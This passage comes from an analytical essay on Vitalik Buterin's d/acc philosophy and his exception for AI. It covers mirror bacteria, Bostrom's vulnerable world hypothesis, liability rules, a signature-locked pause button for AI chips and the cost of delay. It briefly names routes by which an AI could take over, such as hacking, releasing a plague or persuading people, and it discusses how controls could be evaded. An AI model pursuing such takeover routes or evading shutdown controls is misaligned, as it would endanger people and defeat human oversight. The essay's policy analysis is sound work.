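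The entries on survival are the least certain. *My techno-optimism* appeared a year before the warning about mirror life and doesn't mention it. Buterin's claim that "islands of civilization" would outlast any artificial pandemic is plausible for a disease that spreads from person to person, because isolated communities might never catch it. But the specialists in the forecasting study did not rule out extinction even from such a disease. A nuclear war would probably leave some regions undamaged, although Buterin expects most of the deaths to come from the collapse of supply chains. Mirror bacteria might kill not only people but also the crops and animals that survivors needed, and the bacteria could remain in the soil for as long as anyone was left. But they might kill a large share of species without killing all of them, and people in sealed shelters who grew their own food might survive.

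An obedient AI system could help a dictator watch and control everyone. A pathogen is a poor tool for ruling people because it can infect the attacker's own population, and mirror bacteria would be an even poorer one. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not gain permanent control of the world, and nine countries now have them.

Defence against nuclear weapons, in the narrow sense of stopping missiles, mostly fails. A shield that stopped 95% of 1,000 missiles would still let 50 through. Countries rely on deterrence instead, which works partly because everyone can see who fired. Deterrence is weaker against pathogens because, as Buterin notes, an artificial plague might never be traced to its maker, but there are practical defences against most pathogens. Nobody knows what free nanomachines would be like, so nobody can say whether defences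 against them would work.

AI's entry in the last row is mixed because narrow tools could provide some, but probably not all, of the benefits of superintelligence without the danger. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous sometimes helps vaccine designers, though most of medicine doesn't need it. Nuclear power stations don't require bombs, but the plants that enrich their fuel can also produce material for weapons.

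AI is the only technology in the table without a "no", which supports treating it as the largest exception. But one criterion, inseparable benefits, concerns how much people would lose by giving up a technology, while the others concern how dangerous it is. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, in 2024, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at about 8% or 9%. He agreed with his host, Rob Wiblin, that a probability of this size makes it hard to know what to do, because slowing down would also mean losing very large benefits. Mirror bacteria don't present this dilemma, because even a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to about 800,000 deaths on average, which far outweighs their foreseeable benefits.

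Buterin's argument that AI is a new kind of thing also applies to mirror life. His short list of events comparable to AI includes the origin of life, and a mirror organism would be close to a second origin. The good record of telephones and aeroplanes is no better evidence about a new type of life than about a new type of mind.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom raises a more general problem with making an exception only for AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both beneficial and harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't forget an invention.

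His best example is an atomic bomb that anyone could make at home from ordinary materials. Physics happens not to allow this, but nobody could have been sure of that before scientists did the research. If it had been possible, a few murderous people in every country could have destroyed cities, and no government could have stopped them all.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in basic ways. At present, governments can't reliably stop every small group from doing something forbidden, countries can't reliably solve problems together, and human motives vary so widely that somebody may want to do almost anything. Bostrom defines devastation as a loss at least comparable to the death of 15% of the world's population.

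Suppose one technology in 200 is a black ball. The chance of drawing 100 technologies without a black ball is then about 61%, so a clean record would not be surprising. But the chance of drawing at least one in the next 300 is about 78%. Even if Buterin is entirely right about AI, it may be only one of several dangerous technologies.

Bostrom's main remedies conflict with d/acc. He thinks a world with a black ball like the home-made bomb would need extremely effective policing, and he imagines everyone wearing a device that constantly records sound and video. He recognises that such a system could support a tyranny, and it would provide the kind of surveillance that Buterin fears could make a dictatorship permanent. It would also have to exist before anyone knew which technology required it.

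Mirror life is evidence both for and against Bostrom's urn metaphor. It may be close to a black ball, and Buterin's essay didn't list it among the dangers, so a list of exceptions that includes only AI is probably too short. But scientists recognised the danger at least ten years before anyone could create mirror life, whereas in the urn nobody sees a ball's colour until it is out. They asked whether the organism would spread by itself and whether anyone could stop it, which they could do without putting all of biology under suspicion. People may not notice the next danger so early, since some of these scientists had themselves been working towards mirror life for years.

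The urn metaphor also leaves out d/acc's main idea, that a technology's danger depends partly on the world it enters. A new virus could devastate a world of crowded, badly ventilated offices but do far less harm in one with clean air. Better defences would therefore make some black balls less dangerous, though they wouldn't do much about a home-made atomic bomb.

### How d/acc treats biological risk

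Buterin takes engineered pandemics seriously, but he doesn't ask for a general halt to biotechnology. *My techno-optimism* compares his approach to the water engineering that defeated cholera in the 19th century. Engineers cleaned the water for everybody instead of relying on each household's behaviour, and Buterin wants to do the same for air. Balvi, a fund started with a windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, has paid for work on air filters, cheap rapid tests, vaccines and far-UVC light. It requires the results to be open source. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air of an occupied room and barely penetrates human skin, although researchers are still studying its long-term safety.

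These measures don't have to be perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air prevents half of those infections, and rapid tests get people to stay home in time to prevent 40% of the rest, each case leads to 0.9 new ones on average. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases would then have about 350 new cases in the tenth round of infection, compared with 59 million if nobody did anything. Vaccines could arrive later and still help, and AI may speed up their design.

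Defences such as air filters and germicidal light are a good reason not to extend the AI exception to biology as a whole. They work against natural and artificial germs alike, and nobody has to identify the attacker first. A general halt to research would also delay vaccines and tests for existing diseases. Governments can add a narrow ban on the most dangerous experiments on ordinary pathogens, as the United States has done for federally funded research.

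The same defences would only partly protect people against mirror bacteria. Filters catch particles by their physical properties, and ultraviolet light should damage mirror DNA just as it damages ordinary DNA, so people would be safer inside a building with both than outdoors. But the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that existing health tools might not detect a mirror organism, and vaccines depend on an immune response that would probably be weak.

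The larger problem is that a building protects only the people inside it. The calculation for the virus works because the virus needs people to spread, so it disappears once each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person. Mirror bacteria might multiply in soil, water, plants and animals even if everyone stayed indoors, and people would still have to grow food outside.

For mirror life, then, d/acc has to rely on the other half of its rule, which is to discourage technologies that favour attack. Mirror life fits the conditions that Sandberg found favourable to a ban unusually well, because at present it would take large, expensive facilities to make and few people want it. Regulators would have to watch a small number of specialised laboratories and suppliers, which is far less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer.

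Even so, the ban would need the cooperation of governments that distrust one another. The RAND report summarised by Homeland Security News Wire advises the United States to work openly with China, because secret research or an agreement limited to allies could start the competition that a ban is meant to prevent. A ban would also be easier to agree on now than later, since the work is likely to become cheaper and simpler, according to the UN board, and so within reach of more people.

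## Whether the exception is consistent with the rest of the position

Buterin can make an exception for AI without contradicting himself, but only if he bases it on features that another technology could share. The measures he has proposed are harder to reconcile with d/acc, which reflects a distrust of central authority. In an emergency, he would give a few international bodies a great deal of power by letting them switch off most of the world's AI computing. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. A ten-year delay would probably be worthwhile if it reduced that risk by a few percentage points.

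### Three readings of the exception

Buterin may be making a true exception to techno-optimism. New inventions would then get the benefit of the doubt because of technology's good record, but AI would not because it is a different kind of thing. He may instead be applying d/acc's ordinary rule, which already discourages technologies that favour attack or concentrate power. Or he may be engaging in special pleading, holding AI to a stricter standard without a relevant difference to justify it.

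These readings imply different predictions about how Buterin would judge other technologies. If AI is a true exception because of what it could do, anything else that could do the same should lose the benefit of the doubt too, probably starting with mirror bacteria. If he is applying his ordinary rule, he should be wary of a technology to the extent that it helps attackers or rulers, and he should welcome a superintelligence that helped neither. If his exception is special pleading, he should be more lenient toward other technologies that have the features he objects to in AI.

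Buterin's writings support more than one reading. *My techno-optimism* discusses AI before it introduces d/acc, under the heading "AI is fundamentally different from other tech, and it is worth being uniquely careful", so it doesn't present his verdict on AI as a result of d/acc's rule. His use of opinion polls also suggests that he treats AI separately. He was surprised that people would rather delay a dangerous technology by ten years than let anyone monopolise it, and he worried that many of them had come to undervalue technology. For superintelligence, he treated the same preference as a good reason not to trust a single developer.

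His later writings sound more like the ordinary rule. In February 2026, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he wrote that both Ethereum and his view of advanced AI are about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". A year earlier, in *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) described how an AI system might take over the world by hacking our computers, releasing a plague or persuading us to trust it, and he answered each threat with a matching kind of defence. He is also wary of military technology, even defensive kinds, because someone who builds weapons out of sympathy for Ukraine can't control who uses them a year later in another war.

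The friendly superintelligence is the best test, because the readings lead to different conclusions about it. Suppose it protected everyone equally, made attacks almost impossible and took orders from no ruler. D/acc's ordinary rule gives little reason to refuse it, except that the machine would itself be a central authority. Buterin refuses it because people would no longer decide their own future. He makes the same objection to a stable world of many superintelligences, which would have no central authority. The ordinary rule therefore explains his fear of AI-run dictatorships and AI-assisted attacks, but not his whole position.

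The charge of special pleading is strongest against Buterin's support for merging with AI. An uploaded person would be a new type of mind that could think far faster than other people and copy herself. A few such people might gain permanent power over everyone else. Buterin denies superintelligent AI the benefit of the doubt for much the same reasons, yet he calls merging a happy path. He can point to a relevant difference, since the merged mind would start with a human's values and keep some human agency. That is a good reason to prefer merging to building an independent AI system, but not to be any less careful about it.

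Buterin could avoid the charge of inconsistency by stating the exception as a general rule that a technology loses the benefit of the doubt if it could do irreversible harm before anyone could correct it, or if it could take the final say away from humans. Superintelligence meets both conditions, mirror bacteria may meet the first, and telephones meet neither. A merged human-machine mind in which the machine did nearly all the thinking would probably meet the second.

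This wording would also pass the moral test Buterin used against Scott Alexander in November 2026, which asks what would happen if everyone did the same. If everyone could exempt whatever technology they personally feared, opponents of vaccines and nuclear power would claim exceptions too, and little would be left of techno-optimism. If the exception instead depended on a stated condition, opponents of vaccines would have to show that a vaccine could do irreversible harm to humanity before anyone could stop using it.

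### The objection that every technology seemed different

Accelerationists reply that people have always said this. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen argues that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic in which people believed it would destroy society. He allows that a panic can start from a reasonable concern, but says it inflates the concern until nobody can think clearly. He also warns that some people calling for regulation stand to profit from it, such as heads of AI companies who want protection from new competitors.

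This is a fair warning that such fears have often been wrong, and Buterin accepts most of the examples, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong. People in 1945 who thought nuclear weapons were unlike earlier weapons were right, and someone who dismissed every claim that a technology was different would have dismissed theirs too. Governments later treated nuclear weapons differently by limiting their spread, which Buterin counts as a case where slowing a technology has worked so far.

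Whether the exception is consistent depends on whether AI differs from earlier technologies in a relevant way. Ruxandra Teslo, in remarks to The New York Times that Mowshowitz reprints, says that the people who want to hand control to AI have reversed Silicon Valley's founding myth. For the first time, she says, the stated goal of technology is to reduce human agency. That is too strong as a description of the whole industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say publicly that humans should stay in control. Still, some people do want to hand government over to AI, which nobody proposed for earlier technologies such as electric lighting.

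Like Buterin, Jack Clark of Anthropic admires technology but makes an exception for AI. He worked as a technology journalist because technology fascinated him, and he says he came to his view of AI reluctantly. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) argues that people are sure to lose if they refuse to believe AI is a real creature. His exception is milder than Buterin's, because he wants people to face their fear so they can tame AI and live with it. His agreement is only modest evidence, since he leads a company of the kind Andreessen suspects of wanting regulation for its own benefit.

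### Whether steering needs a central power

The accelerationists' other objection is that d/acc can't steer technology without the central power it distrusts. In their April 2026 debate on the a16z crypto show, Buterin and Guillaume Verdon discussed whether AI progress can or should be steered. Verdon had published his reasons against steering four years earlier, when he and bayeslord wrote that no regulator understands markets well enough to direct them. He has also often warned that rules made in the name of safety could leave AI in the hands of a few organisations, and Buterin should find this the hardest part of his case to dismiss. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a long commentary on Verdon's earlier debate with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, describes him as more reasonable there than the character he plays online.

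Buterin answers that people can steer together without putting anyone in command. In a passage that Coinlive reposted, he describes how the Ethereum community tries to keep large pools of investors from dominating the network and to spread its computers around the world. As with the effort to reduce Prysm's share, people persuaded one another, without an authority that could force them.

This works for the half of d/acc that promotes some technologies, but much less well for the half that discourages others. Anyone can pay for better air filters without asking others to stop doing anything. Discouragement depends on people complying. The Ethereum community could tolerate a few operators who ignored its advice, but a single developer who did the same might build a dangerous superintelligence.

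Buterin made a similar point in *d/acc: one year later*. He argued that a refusal to advance is unstable in any world that isn't totalitarian, because whoever cheats most and finds believable excuses gets ahead. Slowing down can work in some places and for a while, he wrote, but not forever. He directed this argument at people who want to slow technology in general, but it applies equally to his own proposals for slowing AI, which may be why he calls them "temporary stopgaps".

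### Liability first

The 2023 essay contained hardly any such proposals. Buterin later admitted that it had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He found the criticism from people in AI safety most convincing. They said that his programme might be enough if strong AI were 50 years away, but that human-level AI could arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. So he considered what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence were only five years away.

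He would begin with liability, which lets people who are harmed sue those responsible. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to raise money for her company, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers and holds its records for ransom. The hospital might sue the user, the business that offered her the agent as a service, or the developer that built the model.

Buterin prefers to put liability on users. They decide what the system does, so the threat of a lawsuit should make them want tools that keep checking with them, and developers will then want to build such tools. He also thinks user liability gives companies less reason to close their models, check everyone's identity or spy on customers. Because many users couldn't pay for a disaster, he would accept liability for deployers and developers too. He describes this broader liability as a tax on control. People may build things they don't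 control, but if they keep control of what they build, they must use perhaps a fifth of that control for the public's purposes.

He adds the less familiar idea of holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable as well. The hospital in the example would then be partly responsible because it had left its computers easy to break into. This would give every owner of a computer network or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it, though it seems harsh on a victim. The idea fits d/acc well because it would strengthen defences everywhere without a central authority deciding which ones to build.

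Liability works best for harms that someone can pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a one-in-1,000 risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Its financial incentive to be careful is about a hundredth of what it should be. And if everyone dies, nobody is left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested reducing this gap by awarding extra damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. That would help if smaller accidents come first, but not if the first serious failure is already a catastrophe.

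Another gap Buterin sees is that governments usually exempt their own armed forces, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules. He thinks the armed forces are the most likely culprits if superintelligence brings disaster.

### A pause button for the world's AI chips

If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of everyone treating the problem as a wartime emergency could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

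One option would be to put a trusted chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one with no link to the military. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the bodies would have to let all the machines run or none, and couldn't quietly spare a favoured company or army. Ordinary laptops would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of a weekly check to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to them.

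The proposal is more decentralised than it first appears, because the bodies would not read anyone's data, run the machines themselves or choose who may build AI. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally, by agreement. He contrasts this with a plan associated with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the United States would race to a decisive lead and then press China to accept limits.

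But because the machines need all three signatures, any one body could stop them all, which is useful in an emergency. If each body independently had a 60% chance of recognising the danger in time, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. This veto also makes mistakes and blackmail easier. If each body had a 5% chance in a given year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown that year would be about 14%. A body that could stop most of the world's AI could also demand a lot in return for its signature. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent most of these shutdowns, but would also make a justified one harder to trigger.

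The scheme would need enforcement too. Coinlive reports that one critic called the idea naive without military force to back it, which he thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that it would be very hard, but said that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is hard to some degree. A government that distrusted the three bodies could make chips without the lock, and random inspections would work only where inspectors could go. So although the button itself spreads power fairly well, the system needed to enforce it might not.

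A shutdown would also harm defenders, since most hospitals and banks that use AI to repair their software rent it from the data centres that the scheme would stop. An attacker with a few thousand unlocked chips could have an advantage over them during a year of shutdown. Buterin's proposal would be safer if the defensive work could move to the 1–10% of computing power that stayed on.

The benefit would also wear off. If better methods let researchers get the same results each year with a third of the previous year's computing power, they would offset a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. Methods would probably improve more slowly with fewer computers to experiment on, so the effect would last longer. Buterin estimates that a laptop may be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He therefore wants to use any pause to build the defences that d/acc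 recommends.

### Critics who think this is too little

People who think AI may soon kill everyone find the proposals far too weak for the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that someone helping to build something that dangerous should ordinarily stop, and needs a very good reason not to. By that standard, Buterin puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because he would let developers go ahead, make them liable for accidents and keep a switch ready in case the danger becomes obvious.

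Part of the answer is that Buterin isn't sure the danger is so near. His November 2026 essay describes two schools of thought. One expects AI to be a revolution on the scale of industrialisation or the internet, while the other thinks the world may be less than three years from an AI that could destroy it. He says members of the second school will naturally wonder whether companies still building at full speed are a death cult. He thinks anyone with more than medium confidence about where the world is going is "totally crazy". He also describes how he would approach AI safety if he believed more strongly in superintelligence and were more opposed to open-weight models.

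So Buterin is choosing policies under uncertainty, which helps explain why he both fears AI and is lenient towards it. A good policy should then do little harm whichever school turns out to be right. The pause button does fairly well by this test, because if AI proves to be another industrial revolution, the world will have spent some money on chips and signatures it didn't need. Open weights do worse, because nobody can recall them if the pessimists turn out to be right. A short wait before releasing the weights of the most capable models would do little harm if the optimists are right, and it might prevent a catastrophe if they are wrong. Buterin's doubts therefore support more caution about releasing frontier models than he usually shows, but not an outright ban on open models.

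### Who decides when a tool has become the exception

Buterin welcomes AI that works as a tool but wants unique care with superintelligence. Somebody has to decide when a system has crossed from one to the other, and no single measurement seems to be enough for that.

Lawmakers have tried using training cost to decide which models to regulate. A California bill, SB-1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Some critics called it a threat to open-source AI, but Buterin disagreed because it covered only the most powerful models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was nearly as good as the best then available and had cost about $6 million to train. Other developers were getting better answers by spending more on computing after training, while the model worked on a question.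 Buterin concluded that the bill, like most regulation, was too closely tailored to the technology of its day.

Measures of ability have their own problems. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but the figures don't show how the models compare with people. METR's time horizon no longer works for the strongest models. A lead that keeps widening, as with the runaway leader Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, would also be a reason for alarm, but a company could hide its lead by keeping its best model secret.

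A group of AI systems can also cross the line when none of its members has, and testing each system separately would not detect this. According to Coinspeaker, Buterin would like Ethereum to let AI agents pay one another, put down deposits and settle disputes without a central intermediary. Each agent might do only small, routine jobs for its owner. But if a million of them traded mostly with one another, they could end up running a large part of the economy without any human reviewing the result.

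The pause button avoids part of the problem because nobody has to classify individual models. The three bodies would only have to decide when to press it. Buterin says they should press it if a nearly superintelligent AI starts doing things that risk catastrophe, which still leaves much to judgment. The attack on Hugging Face might count, but three cautious international bodies would probably not have shut down most of the world's AI over a break-in that people stopped within days.

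Using several signs together would be more sensible than waiting for a perfect one. Human supervision could increase as tests showed a system becoming more capable or more autonomous, with a shutdown reserved for the most worrying results. Someone independent of the developer would need to run the tests, because the developer has the most to lose if its system fails. The more people would lose from a shutdown, the more alarming the results would have to be to justify one.

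### What a ten-year delay would have to achieve

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent 30% of those deaths, and a ten-year delay means losing this benefit for ten years, the delay would lead to 60 million × 0.3 × 10, or 180 million, additional deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, so the delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by 180 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 2.2 percentage points.

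Comparing the deaths a delay would cause with the risk it would remove supports both Buterin's reluctance to delay technology and his exception for AI. A delay that led to 180 million deaths and achieved nothing would be one of the worst decisions ever made, as Andreessen insists. But in 2024 Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at about 8% or 9%. If that outcome were extinction, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it removed roughly a quarter of the risk, or 2.2 percentage points. For most other technologies, the chance of extinction is too small for any delay to reduce it by that much.

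The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would prevent 30% of deaths | 2.2 points |
| Superintelligence would prevent every death | 7.3 points |
| AI tools would provide half of the 30% during the delay anyway | 1.1 points |
| Each prevented death adds 10 years of life, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.5 points |
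| People born in the next 1,000 years count too, at 130 million a year | 0.13 points |

Each row keeps the assumptions of the first except where stated. Most of the changes favour delay, largely because people lose more from extinction than from an early death, or because extinction affects more people.

The calculation omits some considerations that make the case for delay less clear. It assumes that a delay would make AI safer, which is true only if people use the time well. A badly enforced delay might let the most reckless developer take the lead, or require the surveillance that Buterin fears. During the ten years, people would still face the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics without whatever help a superintelligence could give. The calculation also counts only deaths, so a permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects alive would not count as a harm.

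Shorter pauses need much less justification. On the basic assumptions, each year of delay leads to 18 million more deaths, so it has to cut the risk by only 0.22 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a one-year shutdown would halve the risk, it would be worth ordering once the risk reached 0.44%, long before anyone could be sure of the danger. This calculation leaves out the harm from switching off the AI that people already use, which could be considerable.

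### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

Nick Bostrom is much less patient in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal illness than like playing Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine, and superintelligence might provide it.

His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they might live another 1,400 years on average. Building it would therefore give them a longer life expectancy unless the chance of disaster is above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

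That figure is much larger than 7.3 points because Bostrom compares building superintelligence with never building it. If people never build it, everyone now alive loses the extra centuries, whereas if they wait ten years, only those who die in the meantime do. A person who accepted Bostrom's 97% could therefore still prefer to wait.

How long to wait depends on how fast AI is getting safer. If superintelligence would prevent every death, each year of waiting means that about 0.7% of the people now alive die who could have been saved. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20% and safety research removes a quarter of what is left each year. In the first year of waiting the risk falls by five points, which far outweighs those deaths. In the eighth year it would fall by less than 0.7 points, so people should stop waiting after seven years. If the risk fell by only half a point a year from the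 start, waiting would not be worthwhile at all. Bostrom's fuller models also allow for quality of life and for people who care less about distant years. In many of them, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's proposed pause resembles Buterin's pause button, which would also stop progress for a year or two near the critical moment. But Bostrom recommends hurrying until then, which makes a pause harder to arrange, since the companies and countries that have raced to that point have the most to lose by being first to stop.

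Critics' main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which he does deliberately. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if all the people who might ever live count equally, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who gives future people even a little weight will want to wait much longer than he suggests in the 2026 paper.

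The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient decides whether to risk her own life, while the developers of a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including those of children and of people who would rather keep their 40 years. The figure of 1,400 years is a guess, and ordinary medical research with AI tools might provide some of those years at far less risk.

Buterin would also object, because he would refuse to live as the pet of a superintelligence, even for centuries. For him, a longer life alone doesn't justify giving up human primacy. To use Bostrom's method, he would first have to decide how many years of life human primacy is worth.
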